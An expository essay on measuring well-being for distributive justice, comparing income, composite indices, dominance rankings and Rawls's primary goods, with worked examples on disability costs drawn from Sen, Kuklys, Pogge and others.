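# Single-Valued and Multi-Valued Measures of Well-Being

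## What a measure of well-being has to do

A measure of well-being is whatever people use to judge how well off someone is. Income is the most familiar, but health, years of schooling, reported satisfaction with life and legal rights have also been used. Governments use such measures to decide who gets help and to see whether life is improving from year to year. Theories of distributive justice, which set out how a society should share benefits and burdens, also need a measure, because nobody can call a distribution unfair without some way to tell who fares badly under it.

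John Rawls and Amartya Sen made the choice of measure a subject of its own in philosophy. In 1971 Rawls proposed comparing people by their primary goods, which are the rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and social bases of self-respect that citizens need whatever their aims. Sen objected in a 1979 lecture that people with the same goods can lead very different lives, because conversion, which means turning resources into things a person can actually do or be, is harder for some than for others. For example, in a city full of stairs, a wheelchair user will find it harder to get to work than a runner on the same salary. Sen proposed comparing people by their capabilities instead, meaning their real opportunities to do or be something of value, such as moving about or being well nourished.

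That dispute also raises the more practical question of how many values a measure should give each person. A single number ranks everyone, and a neighbour or an auditor can look it up. But it leaves out information. A salary figure, for example, is the same whether the earner is well or ill. A measure with several values can include both salary and health, but then someone has to decide how much illness counts against salary, or else leave some people unranked. Later sections cover income, Rawls's index, Sen's capabilities, the indices that the United Nations publishes, an American state's ranking of medical treatments and a measure from machine learning.

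### The measure and the rule

Anderson (2010), in *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*, holds that every theory of distributive justice must specify a measure, which she calls a "metric", and a rule for how the thing measured should be distributed. In the claim "Everyone should have the same income", income is the measure and equality is the rule. Either can change without the other. For example, a theory could keep income as the measure but require the greatest benefit to the worst off, which is roughly what Rawls asks for, or it could keep equality as the rule but apply it to health.

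People who don't distinguish a measure from a rule tend to argue about one and take the other for granted. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, finds this among computer scientists, whose "fairness metrics" usually combine the two in a single phrase.

Changing the rule for distributing resources may not make up for a crude measure of well-being. For example, an office that measures well-being by income, which misses disability, could give disabled people more income. Lundgard reports several objections to this approach. The extra money may not cover the accommodations a person needs, an employer can still refuse to alter a workplace, and the payment may come across as pity. A simpler problem is that the office must first find out who is disabled and how badly, so it is already using information other than income.

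Anderson divides the goods a measure can cover into subjective ones, such as happiness and the satisfaction of preferences, and objective ones. Her objective goods include resources, which lie outside the person (income, job opportunities, legal rights), and functionings, which are states of the person (literacy, health, mobility, being able to appear in public without shame). A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning.

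### Three people and two figures

Three invented people will do for most of the argument. The health score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is full health.

| | Yearly income | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30,000 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 40,000 | 0.5 |
| Cem | 25,000 | 0.4 |

A single-valued measure gives each person one number. Income alone is such a measure, and it ranks Ben first, Ana second and Cem third. Health alone is another, and it ranks Ana ahead of Ben.

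A composite index also ends in one number per person, but the number comes from several dimensions by way of weights and a formula. The weights fix how much each dimension counts. Income and health come in different units, so whoever builds the index has to put them on a common scale first. Dividing each income by 50,000 turns the three incomes into 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. A simple index is then

score = *w* × (income ÷ 50,000) + (1 − *w*) × health,

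where *w* is the weight on income. Three choices of *w* give these scores:

| Weight on income | Ana | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.725 | 0.475 |

Ben overtakes Ana once the weight on income passes two thirds, though nothing about their lives has changed. The ranking also depends on the choice to divide income by 50,000, which was arbitrary too. If we divide by 100,000 instead, Ben overtakes Ana only when the weight passes 0.8, so at a weight of 0.75 Ana is back in front. Anyone who wants to dispute the weights of an index therefore needs to look at its scaling as well.

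A multi-valued measure gives each person several values and does not reduce them to one. Ana's result is the pair 30,000 and 0.9.

A mixed measure combines numbers with qualitative evidence such as testimony. Suppose an interviewer records Ben's account of how colleagues have treated him since he fell ill, and adds it to his two figures. Lundgard associates such evidence with ethnography and narrative research, and thinks it much less likely to produce a clear ranking of people. That seems right, since there is no formula for combining a transcript with a salary. The interviewer could score the transcript from 0 to 10, but the measure would then be multi-valued again and would leave out most of what Ben said.

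### From values to rankings

Measures that give each person several values can still rank some people through dominance. One person dominates another by being at least as well off in every dimension and better off in at least one. Ana dominates Cem, with an income of 30,000 against 25,000 and health of 0.9 against 0.4. Ben also dominates Cem, with an income of 40,000 against 25,000 and health of 0.5 against 0.4. Cem is therefore the worst off of the three, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require choosing weights. Any index that rises with both income and health will rank Cem last, which is why Cem comes last in every row of the table above.

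The dominance test gives no result for Ana and Ben, because he has more money and she has better health. Dominance therefore yields a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of people uncompared. Being uncompared is different from being equally well off. If Ana and Ben were equally well off, a raise of 1,000 for Ana would put her ahead. Under dominance the raise changes nothing, because Ben still has more money and worse health. A complete ranking compares every pair. Income alone gives a complete ranking, and so does the index once someone has fixed the weights.

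The clear result that Cem is worst off depended partly on the numbers in the example. If his health were 0.6, Ana would still dominate him but Ben would not, and there would be no single worst-off person. Pairs in which neither person dominates the other become more common as dimensions are added. If people's standing in one dimension were independent of their standing in the others, and there were no ties, one person in a random pair would dominate the other half the time with two dimensions, a quarter of the time with three and about once in 500 with ten. The true rates of dominance are higher because real dimensions tend to go together (richer people are on average healthier). Still, each dimension added to capture a real difference between people can leave more pairs unranked.

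A partial or complete ranking need not show how far apart people are, but an interval ranking does. Estlund (2016) explains the idea with places on a map, though *Just and Juster* is about how just whole societies are. One can know that Halifax is farther from Detroit than Toronto is, and still want to know how much farther.

The scores 1, 2 and 3 have equal gaps. Multiplying them by 5 and adding 10 gives 15, 20 and 25, which changes the unit and the zero point but keeps the gaps equal. Squaring the original scores gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the order but makes the second gap 5 and the first only 3. If only the order is known, the squared scores are as good as the originals, and it is meaningless to say that the gaps are equal. Interval information is the information that stays the same when the unit and zero point change. A ratio scale carries more information because it has a natural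 zero. Income has one, so we can say that Ben earns 1.6 times what Cem earns. Estlund adds that each richer scale requires the theorist to have more information. Someone who knows only the order in which Lori ranks films can't work out how much more she likes one than another.

When income and health are kept separate, the overall gap between any two of the three people has no size. Ana leads Cem by 5,000 in income and 0.5 in health, while Ben leads Cem by 15,000 in income and 0.1 in health. Without weights for income and health, there is no way to say which lead is bigger overall.

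A single number doesn't automatically provide an interval ranking, which compares the sizes of differences. Ben earns 10,000 more than Ana, but most people would guess that this makes a smaller difference in well-being than a gap of 10,000 between two very poor people. Lundgard says that single-valued quantities permit interval rankings, but not all of them do. Finishing places in a race are single numbers, and they don't show whether the winner won by a second or a minute.

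An "interval ranking", which contains more information than a plain order, is easy to confuse with an "interval-valued measure". An interval-valued measure gives a person a range when nobody can fix one number, so it contains less information than a single figure. Suppose Ben's medical records are patchy and his doctor will only put his health between 0.35 and 0.65. That range is wide enough to undo the result that Ben dominates Cem, since he doesn't if his true score is 0.35.

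### Which tasks need which ranking

How much of the ranking is needed depends on the task. An office with one grant for the worst-off person only has to identify that person, which it can do from the two separate figures. If it has a second grant for the next worst-off person, it must also compare Ana and Ben, and it can't do that by dominance.

It is harder to identify the worst off when the phrase refers to a group. *Who are the least advantaged?* assumes that benefits have a natural zero and unit and are fully comparable between people, so that no definition of the group fails merely for lack of information. This helps show what information each definition needs. Identifying "the bottom tenth" requires ranking people, while identifying "everyone with less than half the average" requires knowing how much each person has. Thomas Pogge, a defender of Rawls's approach, thinks that Rawls's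 own rule needs a complete interval ranking, which is much more than it took to identify Cem as the worst off.

Setting compensation usually requires knowing how large the gaps in well-being between people are. Suppose the office wants to split a fund between Ben and Cem in proportion to how far each trails Ana on the index. With equal weights, Ben trails by 0.10 and Cem by 0.30, so Ben gets a quarter of the money. Raising the weight on income to 0.6 leaves the order of the three unchanged, but Ben now trails by 0.04 and Cem by 0.26, so Ben's share falls to about 13 percent.

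Suppose instead that the office wants to pay Cem just enough to bring him level with Ana. To find that amount, it needs a complete ranking that includes Cem at every possible income, but it doesn't need the sizes of the gaps in well-being. The amount is 30,000 if the index uses equal weights, but only about 13,300 if income has a weight of 0.75.

Tracking change is easy when everything moves in the same direction. If Cem's income and health both rise over a year, he dominates his former self and is better off. If his income rises but his health falls, dominance doesn't rank him against his former self, just as it doesn't rank Ana against Ben. Claiming that he gained more this year than last again requires comparing the sizes of differences in well-being.

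The same goes for inequality. Sen (1976) points out that the usual measures of inequality are not even defined when welfare is only ranked. He allows that some cases are still clear. For example, if a reform lifts the worse off of two people and lowers the better off without reversing their order, the gap between them shrinks whatever numbers are used to represent the ranking. Sen also expects much more agreement on who is better off than on any particular set of numbers, so an agency that insists on numbers in order to measure inequality will have less agreement behind its statistics.

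Risk is the least obvious reason to measure the size of differences in well-being. Estlund imagines a campaigner who must choose between causes with different chances of success. If one improvement is twice as large as another, a 50% chance of the larger is worth as much as the smaller for certain. If a measure only ranks levels of well-being, "twice as large" has no meaning, and the campaigner cannot use the odds. A ministry choosing between a safe programme and a promising experiment faces the same problem.

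### Publicity

Publicity is the requirement that people can understand a measure, apply it consistently and check its results. Somebody has to collect the figures a measure uses, and other people have to be able to see what the collector did.

The idea of publicity owes much to Rawls, who thought of just institutions as a public system of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that he appealed to publicity when he chose primary goods over welfare, since citizens have no feasible way to measure one another's welfare accurately. An earlier version of that entry quotes a 1998 article by the political philosopher Andrew Williams. On his reading of Rawls, people must be able to have common knowledge that a rule applies, of what it requires in particular, and of how far people comply with it.

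A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example in which each student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

Williams was writing about rules, but his conditions extend easily to measures. Suppose a town council must pay a yearly grant to the worst-off resident. The first condition requires common knowledge among residents that the grant exists and that the rule covers them all. The second requires the measure to identify someone as worst off, which it might not do if it covers both income and health. The third requires that outsiders can confirm the measure's results. Ana can check that Cem was the right choice if the council goes by income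 and the tax rolls are open, but she would need his medical file if it goes by health.

On the encyclopedia's reading, the third condition is less demanding than it sounds. People can tell how well a town keeps to a duty not to litter without knowing who dropped what. Similarly, residents could verify the town's average health from a sample survey without opening anyone's personal file. That is enough to track change across a population, but it doesn't help anyone check who deserved the grant.

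People may be able to read a measure without being able to check it, and they may be able to do both without having agreed to it. The index above fits on one line, and anyone who can multiply can read it. Checking Ana's score also requires her payslips and her health record. Neither step shows that Ana or Ben agrees with the index, since nobody asked them whether income should count for half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's full ideal of publicity in his later work required citizens to accept the principles of justice, to know that others accept them, and to be able to see the whole justification. The definition of publicity given above covers only reading and checking, so a fully transparent index can satisfy it even if half the population would reject the weights.

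The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three arguments for these requirements. First, people can't freely endorse constraints they can't make out. Second, they can't enjoy upholding fair institutions together if they never see one another doing so, much as an orchestra would get little pleasure from a concert its players couldn't hear. Third, people are more likely to go on supporting institutions they can see are just.

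G. A. Cohen, a philosopher and critic of Rawls, thought the demand excessive. He considered the principle that women should not have to do more housework than men for no good reason. If a husband refuses to wash up because his back hurts, his wife would have to know how bad the pain is and compare everything else each of them has done around the house to judge him. She can't, but it would be strange to give up the principle for that reason, since people can make an honest effort to follow it. The example is persuasive for a couple who trust each other, but less so for a benefits office dealing with thousands of strangers, some of whom have a reason to overstate their pain. Measures of well-being are mostly used in offices of that kind.

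*Publicity and Egalitarian Justice* (2008) doubts that Rawls held a version of the publicity requirement strong enough to exclude Cohen's demanding reading of Rawls's rule, and argues that this reading can satisfy suitably modest versions. So it makes sense to treat publicity as something a measure can have more or less of.

### Sensitivity, and the claim to test

Sensitivity is the degree to which a measure responds to differences in people and their circumstances that affect how well they live. Income is not very sensitive. Lundgard describes two people with equal incomes, one of whom has a disability that is expensive because of barriers and missing accommodations. A measure based on income would rate them equally well off. A careful official could correct part of this error by subtracting the extra expenses from the disabled person's income. Stigma, shunning and segregation are harder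 to correct for, because they lie in how people treat one another, and it's unclear what sum to subtract.

A composite index of income and health is a better measure than income alone because the score changes when health changes. But the score doesn't show which component changed. With equal weights, Ana scores 0.75, and so does a person with an income of 45,000 and health of 0.6. Anyone who saw only the scores would judge them equally well off and couldn't tell which of them needed a doctor.

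The cases will test the claim that a single number gains publicity but loses sensitivity. Lundgard makes this claim about income and extends it to machine learning. Philosophers who favour resource measures expect sensitive measures to do badly on publicity because they need a great deal of information, some of it private. They also argue that because these measures vary with people's circumstances, comparisons between people in different circumstances may be unclear. Anderson disagrees, arguing that capabilities can serve as a public criterion of justice and still respond to the differences in functioning that matter in a democracy.

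The claim can fail in at least two ways. A single number can be hard to check, as when a person reports happiness of 7 out of 10 and nobody else can confirm it, and several numbers can be easy to check, as when income and years of schooling are both on public record. What the numbers measure may also matter more than how many there are. Income misses Ben's illness, and a health score alone would miss Cem's low pay.

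## Income as the measure of who is better off

Ben has an income of 40,000 a year, Ana 30,000 and Cem 25,000, so by income Ben is best off and Cem is worst off. Income is measured in a single unit, so nobody has to choose weights, and the gaps can be found by subtraction. Ben is 10,000 ahead of Ana, who is 5,000 ahead of Cem. Ratios are also meaningful because income has a true zero. For example, Cem's income is five sixths of Ana's.

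Employers, banks and tax offices keep records of income for their own purposes, so an outsider can check a ranking by income without asking the people ranked how they feel. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Inequality, income, and well-being*, doubt that income is an adequate stand-in for well-being, but they grant that measures in money have the obvious advantage that researchers can apply them and that the sizes of the differences are meaningful.

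These records are good for people on a payroll and much worse for everyone else. In *Disability and Poverty*, Braithwaite and Mont (2008) explain why the World Bank's reports on poverty use household consumption instead of income. Where many people work off the books, officials find it difficult and expensive to verify what a household earns. A family that eats from its own garden has income that nobody has priced, and money from relatives abroad is hard to trace. Some people also hide income from the tax authorities. Incomes reported in surveys are usually lower than measured consumption, particularly among the better off. So publicity requires that income be recorded, as well as being a single number.

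### From a household's income to a person's

Most income statistics start from households, and statisticians have to make several choices before they can compare the people in them.

One choice concerns household size. Two people who live together need more money than one, but not twice as much, since they can share a kitchen and a heating bill. An equivalence scale is a rule for converting a household's income into the income that would give a person living alone the same standard of living. Braithwaite and Mont give a common form, in which the statistician divides the household's income by its number of "adult equivalents":

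adult equivalents = (*A* + *αC*)^*θ*

Here *A* is the number of adults, *C* is the number of children and *α* is how much a child needs compared with an adult. The exponent *θ* (theta) reflects how much people save by living together. If *θ* is 1, they save nothing, and the formula divides income by the number of people. If *θ* is 0, extra people cost nothing. With *θ* at 0.6, a household of four adults counts as about 2.3 people.

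Suppose that Ben's 40,000 supports both him and a partner who has no income, while Ana and Cem live alone.

| *θ* | Ben's household counts as | Ben's adjusted income | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 person | 40,000 | Ben, Ana, Cem |
| 0.6 | 1.52 people | 26,400 | Ana, Ben, Cem |
| 1 | 2 people | 20,000 | Ana, Cem, Ben |

Ben goes from first to last although nobody's income has changed. He falls behind Ana once *θ* passes about 0.42 and behind Cem once it passes about 0.68.

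Economists have had little luck finding the true value of *θ*. Braithwaite and Mont report that a main developer of one leading approach later rejected it on theoretical grounds, and they quote a textbook's conclusion that none of the techniques is accurate. In practice *θ* is much like a weight in a composite index, in that anyone can read and apply it but can also reasonably object to it.

Anyone measuring income must also choose how to treat differences in living costs. Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, compares someone whose best option is selling fast food in San Diego for $900 a month with someone whose best option is the same job in Alaska for $910. The Alaskan has the higher income but must spend more than the extra $10 on heating and warm clothes. Pogge proposes subtracting from income what people ordinarily have to spend to have the job at all.

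Comparisons between countries are harder. Economists use purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates based on what money buys in each country. Braithwaite and Mont point out that the goods used to calculate these rates aren't the ones poor people mostly buy. The World Bank's poverty line at the time, $1 per person per day, suited low-income countries in the tropics. For Europe and Central Asia, where people have to heat their homes, the Bank used lines of $2.15 and $4.30.

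Income measures can also miss unequal sharing within a household, because statisticians usually assume that everyone in it benefits equally from its income. If Ben spends 28,000 of the 40,000 on himself and his partner gets 12,000, the partner is worse off than Cem, but no tax record shows it. Some families give less to women and girls. Braithwaite and Mont add that disabled people may get less than an equal share in societies where disability is widely seen as a curse. Sen has argued that researchers can detect such bias against women more easily from deaths, illness and undernourishment than from income data. Pogge accepts that this may be so, but replies that it is a point about evidence. He argues that one can still describe the injustice in terms of resources, as men and boys getting a larger share of what the family has.

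The period over which income is measured also matters. If Cem earned 45,000 last year and Ana earned 30,000 in both years, Cem has the lower income this year but the higher two-year average, 35,000 to Ana's 30,000. People can also save or borrow to even out their spending, which is one more reason the World Bank prefers consumption. Philosophers tend to compare longer periods. Pogge notes that Rawls compares whole lives and so wouldn't object to an economy merely because its worst-paid workers start at $5 an hour and end at $12. A statistician who looked at one year would count the young workers in that economy as worse off than their older colleagues.

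### Gaps in money and gaps in well-being

If the original figures of 40,000, 30,000 and 25,000 still stand after the statisticians have made all these choices, Ben's lead over Ana in money is twice Ana's lead over Cem. Whether it is also twice as large in well-being depends on how much good each extra unit of money does.

A common guess is that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 then adds as much well-being as going from 20,000 to 40,000, although the second step takes twice the money. A raise of 1,000 for Cem adds as much as a raise of 1,600 for Ben, since both are raises of 4 percent. On this scale, Ben's lead over Ana is about 1.6 times Ana's lead over Cem, rather than twice as large.

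Another possible curve besides the logarithm sets well-being equal to −1/*y*³, where *y* is income in tens of thousands. This curve also rises with income but flattens out faster. Ben's lead over Ana is now 0.021 and Ana's lead over Cem is 0.027, so the smaller gap in money has become the larger gap in well-being. All these curves put the three people in the same order, and their incomes don't show which curve is right. Income does give an interval ranking, but its intervals measure differences in money rather than in well-being.

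Zaidi and Burchardt (2005), in *Comparing Incomes When Needs Differ*, related the incomes of British households to their standard of living. According to Braithwaite and Mont, the logarithm of income fitted best, which supports the idea that extra money makes more difference to a poor household than to a rich one. But this evidence is about material living standards in one country, and well-being includes more than those.

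### Sen's conversion argument

The curve relating income to well-being gives the same well-being to everyone with the same income, however well it is chosen. Sen called this a mistake in his 1979 conversion argument, because what people can do with a given income also depends on their bodies and on where they live.

Disability is the clearest case in which income fails to show how well off someone is. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) distinguishes two ways it makes people worse off. The "earning handicap" is that disabled people tend to earn less. The "conversion handicap" is that they get less out of what they earn, because they need money and help for things that other people do unaided. The same person often has both.

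Income data register the earning handicap because lost work lowers household income. Braithwaite and Mont cite a World Bank study of India in which disability lowered a man's chance of having a job by over 30 percent in the rural parts of two states. About 45 percent of households with a disabled member reported that an adult missed work to provide care. The conversion handicap doesn't show up in the same way. If two people each have 30,000 and one of them must spend 6,000 on taxis and extra heating, she has 24,000 left for everything else, while the other has 30,000.

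*Poverty as Capability Deprivation* separates Sen's claim that people need different amounts of resources to reach the same capabilities from his claim that income is only one influence on what people can do. If only the first were true, an official could in principle still use money by working out the right amount for each person, but if other things matter as well, there may be no right amount.

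Kuklys (2005), in *Amartya Sen's Capability Approach*, offers some evidence that things other than income matter to well-being. She built scores for health and housing from British survey answers and tested how far income accounted for them. Braithwaite and Mont report that income had no significant relation to health, and was significantly related to housing in 2000 but not in 1991. This suggests that income is a poor guide to how healthy someone is, though it doesn't show that money has no effect on health.

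### Counting the cost of disability

Wiebke Kuklys, an economist at Cambridge, also estimated the size of the conversion handicap. In *A Monetary Approach to Capability Measurement of the Disabled*, Kuklys (2004) set out the assumptions under which a capability can be treated as household income adjusted for needs. She then estimated an equivalence scale for British households that treats disability as raising a household's needs, much as an extra member does, and used it to recalculate the poverty rate.

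For example, a hypothetical couple with an income of 24,000 a year is above a poverty line of 20,000 for couples. If one of them has an illness that raises the couple's needs by 30 percent, their adjusted income is only about 18,500, the amount that a couple without such an illness would need to be equally well off. They now count as poor, although their actual income hasn't changed.

In Kuklys's data, which are for 1999, the poverty line was 60 percent of median income. *The Idea of Justice* gives her results for individuals:

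| Group | Income used | Share below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Ordinary | 17.9% |
| People in families with a disabled member | Ordinary | 23.1% |
| People in families with a disabled member | Adjusted for disability | 47.4% |

Sen miscalculates the gap between the top and bottom rows. He puts it at nearly 20 percentage points, and attributes a quarter of it to the earning handicap and three quarters to conversion. On his own figures the gap is 29.5 points, with 5.2 from earning and 24.3 from conversion, so conversion accounts for more than four fifths. The correction helps his case, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 17.9 percent figure isn't adjusted for disability and also covers families with disabled members. Comparing the last two rows is safer because they cover the same people, whose poverty rate doubles when their needs are taken into account.

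How far to trust the 47.4 percent depends on the estimate of the extra costs, and those are hard to pin down. Disabled people can report what they spend, but to say how much of it is due to disability they would have to imagine the same life without it. Zaidi and Burchardt work backwards from living standards instead. They compare households with and without a disabled member at the same income. If the households with a disabled member live less well, presumably some of their money is going on the disability. In the simplest version,

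*S* = *αY* + *βD* + *γX* + *k*

where *S* is the standard of living, *Y* is income, *D* is disability, *X* stands for other features of the household and *k* is a constant. (This *α* has nothing to do with the one for children above.) The researchers can't observe *S* directly, so they use a count of the durable goods that a household owns. The extra cost of disability is the additional income that would bring a household back to the standard it would otherwise have had, which is −*β*/*α*. Suppose each extra 1,000 of income goes with 0.2 more durable goods, while disability goes with 1.2 fewer. The extra cost is then 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6 thousand.

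With the logarithm of income in place of *Y*, the cost becomes a percentage of income instead of a fixed sum. If −*β*/*α* is 0.3, a household needs about 35 percent more income, which is 7,000 for a household on 20,000 and 14,000 for one on 40,000. It seems odd that the same bad hip should cost a richer person twice as much. Part of the explanation may be that richer people buy more help and poorer people go without. This is a weakness in the method, because a family that can't afford a hoist hasn't cut back on anything else to pay for one, so its need for a hoist adds nothing to the estimate.

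The result also depends on how researchers measure the standard of living. *Estimating the extra costs of disability* mentions ownership of durable goods and a household's ability to make ends meet. *How Can the Additional Cost Due to Disability Be Taken Into Account* (Blavet, 2024) compares two indicators using French survey data from 2017 to 2019. In Ireland, IHREC's *Adjusting Estimates of Poverty for the Cost of Disability* (2025) covers the living-standards method and equivalence scales. There is little doubt that the costs are substantial, but researchers are still comparing ways to estimate them twenty years after Kuklys's book. A percentage based on one country and one definition of disability shouldn't be applied to another.

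Leaving the costs out is worse, however. Braithwaite and Mont went through 154 World Bank poverty reports and found only 11 that gave a poverty rate for households with disabled members, none of which allowed for extra costs. In Poland in 2004 the rate for these households was 21.0 percent, against 14.8 percent for everyone. But in Russia in 1999 it was 23.8 percent against 24.6, and in Uzbekistan in 2003 it was 23.7 against 27.5, so in both countries these households looked slightly better off than average.

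This is partly because the reports typically counted people as disabled if they received a disability pension, which is a poor test of disability, and counted the pension as income when working out who was poor. The threshold for disability also matters. A 2006 survey in Uzbekistan found no significant link between disability and poverty when it included minor and moderate disabilities, but a strong one when it counted only significant disabilities.

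### Paying disabled people more

If disabled people need more money, an obvious remedy is to give them more, and this works for things that can be bought. Suppose Ben lives alone again and his illness costs him 12,000 a year in taxis, heating and paid help. His income of 40,000 leaves 28,000 for everything else, which is less than Ana's 30,000. A grant of 12,000 would cover those costs and leave him the full 40,000 for everything else.

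But the grant raises Ben's recorded income to 52,000, and anyone who ranks people by income will now consider him much richer. The pensions in the World Bank's reports had the same effect. To rank Ben properly, the office would have to deduct his extra costs from his income, which again requires information about his health. (It could instead deduct what Ben would give up to be well, which gives what economists call his equivalent income.) The corrected figure is more sensitive than his salary, but his neighbours can no longer check it against the tax rolls.

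Some things that would make Ben better off are not for sale to him. Suppose he uses a wheelchair and the nearest station has only stairs. The grant will pay for a taxi, if he can find one that takes wheelchairs, but he can't use it to join his colleagues on the train or to have a lift installed at the station. If the railway installs one, Ben and every other wheelchair user in town can take the train, but nobody's income has changed. A council that tracked only income would count the grant as a benefit but not the lift.

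The lift has limits too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*, almost all writers on disability think both impairment and environment cause limitations, though they disagree about how much each contributes. A lift changes the environment, so if Ben is also in pain, he will still be in pain on the train.

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff observes that cash is only one of many things disabled people ask for, and that they seemingly never ask for it as compensation for the misery of being disabled. They often ask for money because they are poor, having had trouble earning an adequate income. A grant helps with poverty, but it does much less about inaccessible buildings and may do nothing about contempt or exclusion, which some philosophers regard as injustices that money cannot repair.

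### Pogge's reply

Pogge thinks that much of this criticism begs the question. He defends what he calls the resourcist approach, which judges a society's institutions by how they distribute resources. Sen objects that people with equal resources have unequal opportunities, because some convert resources less easily than others. Pogge replies that resourcists know this and still hold that a fair share is a share of resources. In his view, saying that they ignore differences in conversion describes their position without giving a reason to reject it.

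Pogge gives the example of two young workers who do the same work for the same gross wage. Both want money only for what it buys, and one of them gets less out of it. Resourcists can deny without contradiction that the state should tax that worker less, because they think equal work deserves equal pay and equal tax. The worker who gets less out of money can protest that his difficulty isn't his fault. His colleague can answer that it isn't her fault either, and that he is asking for part of her share. Pogge argues that both workers are already assuming an answer to what the state should measure, so neither complaint can settle that question.

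The reply works against anyone who infers injustice directly from Kuklys's figures, but it is a weaker defence of income as a measure of well-being. Decancq and colleagues give three moral reasons for caring about the distribution of income: income may serve as a stand-in for well-being, everyone may have a right to a minimum of resources, and it may matter whether people come by their income fairly. Someone who cares about minimum resources or fair pay can accept the 47.4 percent figure and still ask why the state owes those families more. But for someone who uses income as a stand-in for well-being, unequal conversion makes the measure inaccurate. Ben's 40,000 makes him look better off than he is, whatever the state owes him.

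The practical disagreement is also smaller than it may seem. Pogge thinks that a society built mainly for people who can walk treats others, such as Ben, worse, and that it owes them something for that on resourcist grounds. Similarly, if traffic signals can be seen but not heard, the state might provide blind people with free guide dogs. If the signals are also audible, justice may not require the dogs, even if blind people still get around less easily than others. He would also have the state pay to restore the health of children hurt in traffic accidents, since society chose to have the traffic. The remaining dispute is about disadvantages that society did nothing to cause, such as some inherited conditions. Pogge allows that people may have strong duties of humanity or solidarity to help even then, but he doesn't count these as duties of justice.

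He also does not defend income on its own. He considers resourcism flawed when it defines people's shares by income alone, and complains that Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum sometimes refute that version and then claim to have refuted every version. The resources he has in mind can include rights, education, health care and employment. Income is also only one item in the index used in Rawls's difference principle.

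## Rawls's index of primary goods

Rawls needs a measure of well-being for his difference principle, which applies to a society's main institutions, such as its markets, tax laws and schools. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, states the principle as a condition on inequalities: they must be "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged". Suppose that a society could have any of three economies, with these yearly incomes:

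| Economy | Worst-off group | Best-off group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| B | 26,000 | 60,000 |
| C | 24,000 | 90,000 |

The difference principle selects B. Economy A is equal, but everyone in it has less than the worst-off group has in B. Moving from B to C would give the best-off group another 30,000 but leave the worst-off group with 2,000 less. The principle forbids this, however large the gain at the top. Rawls thinks higher pay can draw people into work that raises production and so improves the prospects of unskilled labourers. He doesn't try to say how far this is true.

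The worst-off people in B need not be the worst-off people in C. Rawls compares the lowest position in each economy, whoever holds it, and judges that position by what a typical holder can expect over a whole life. So anyone who applies the principle has to find the lowest position in each economy and then compare those positions. Both steps are easy if only income counts.

Income is only one of Rawls's primary goods, which also include the powers that come with positions of authority. He therefore defines people's expectations by an index of these goods, and counts one social position as better than another if its index is higher.

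### More pay or more authority

Robert Paul Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, explains why the index is hard to build. (He is not the Jonathan Wolff who wrote about disability.) Dominance settles the choice when one arrangement offers at least as much of every good and more of some, but not when it offers more income and less power than another. Wolff complains that Rawls knows about the problem and glosses over it.

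Three invented occupations show the difficulty. The authority score, from 0 to 10, measures how much say people have over their own and others' work.

| | Yearly income | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 60,000 | 8 |
| Packers | 26,000 | 2 |
| Care aides | 22,000 | 5 |

Managers are better off than packers and aides however income and authority are weighted. Packers earn 26,000 to the aides' 22,000, but they have 2 points of authority to the aides' 5, because a supervisor plans every minute of the packers' day while the aides draw up their own rota. Suppose the government can raise the pay of only one of these two groups. Under the difference principle, the raise should go to whichever is worse off, and that depends on how much income a point of authority is worth. If it is worth 1,000, packers score 28,000 and aides 27,000, so the aides are worse off. If it is worth 2,000, packers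 score 30,000 and aides 32,000, so the packers are worse off. The two groups score the same when a point is worth about 1,333.

### How Rawls makes the problem smaller

Rawls has several ways of limiting how much weighing the index requires. The first comes from the order of his principles. Equal basic liberties have priority over everything else, and fair equality of opportunity has priority over the difference principle. A government may not pay for higher wages at the bottom by taking away the poorest people's right to vote, so nobody has to work out what a vote is worth in wages. In a society that meets these prior demands everyone has the same basic liberties, and the only goods on the list that still vary are authority, income and wealth. (Rawls leaves self-respect aside at this stage "for simplicity".)

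He also compares representative members of broad groups instead of individuals, since a theory that gave separate standing to dairy farmers and wheat farmers would have more claims than anyone could assess. He assumes that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities are within the normal range, which sets aside the most serious differences in conversion.

Rawls further simplifies the index by requiring weights only for the least advantaged. It doesn't have to show how much better off managers are than packers, as long as they are clearly better off, which is often the case because they have more of every good. To find the weights, Rawls asks which combination of goods it would be rational for a representative of the least advantaged group to prefer. He admits that this relies on "intuitive estimates".

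This procedure can't start until someone has identified the worst-off group. Suppose packers value a point of authority at 1,000 and aides value it at 2,000, which is plausible if people choose jobs that suit them. If the government consults the packers, their weights rank the aides as worse off, so it should have consulted the aides. But the aides' weights rank the packers as worse off, so the government would have to go back to the packers.

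Rawls avoids this in practice by using income and wealth as a proxy for the other primary goods. He supposes that people with more authority are generally better off in other respects too, and calls this assumption "safe enough for our purposes". It is safe for managers, but for the other two groups it favours the aides because they have the lower income, and it ignores the good that made the case difficult.

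### Adding leisure

Income is also an odd indicator of how well off people are when they work different hours. The economist Richard Musgrave pointed out in 1974 that a difference principle applied to income favours people who choose leisure over work. Someone who surfs all day and earns nothing would count as among the worst off, and so would have a claim on the taxes of people who work.

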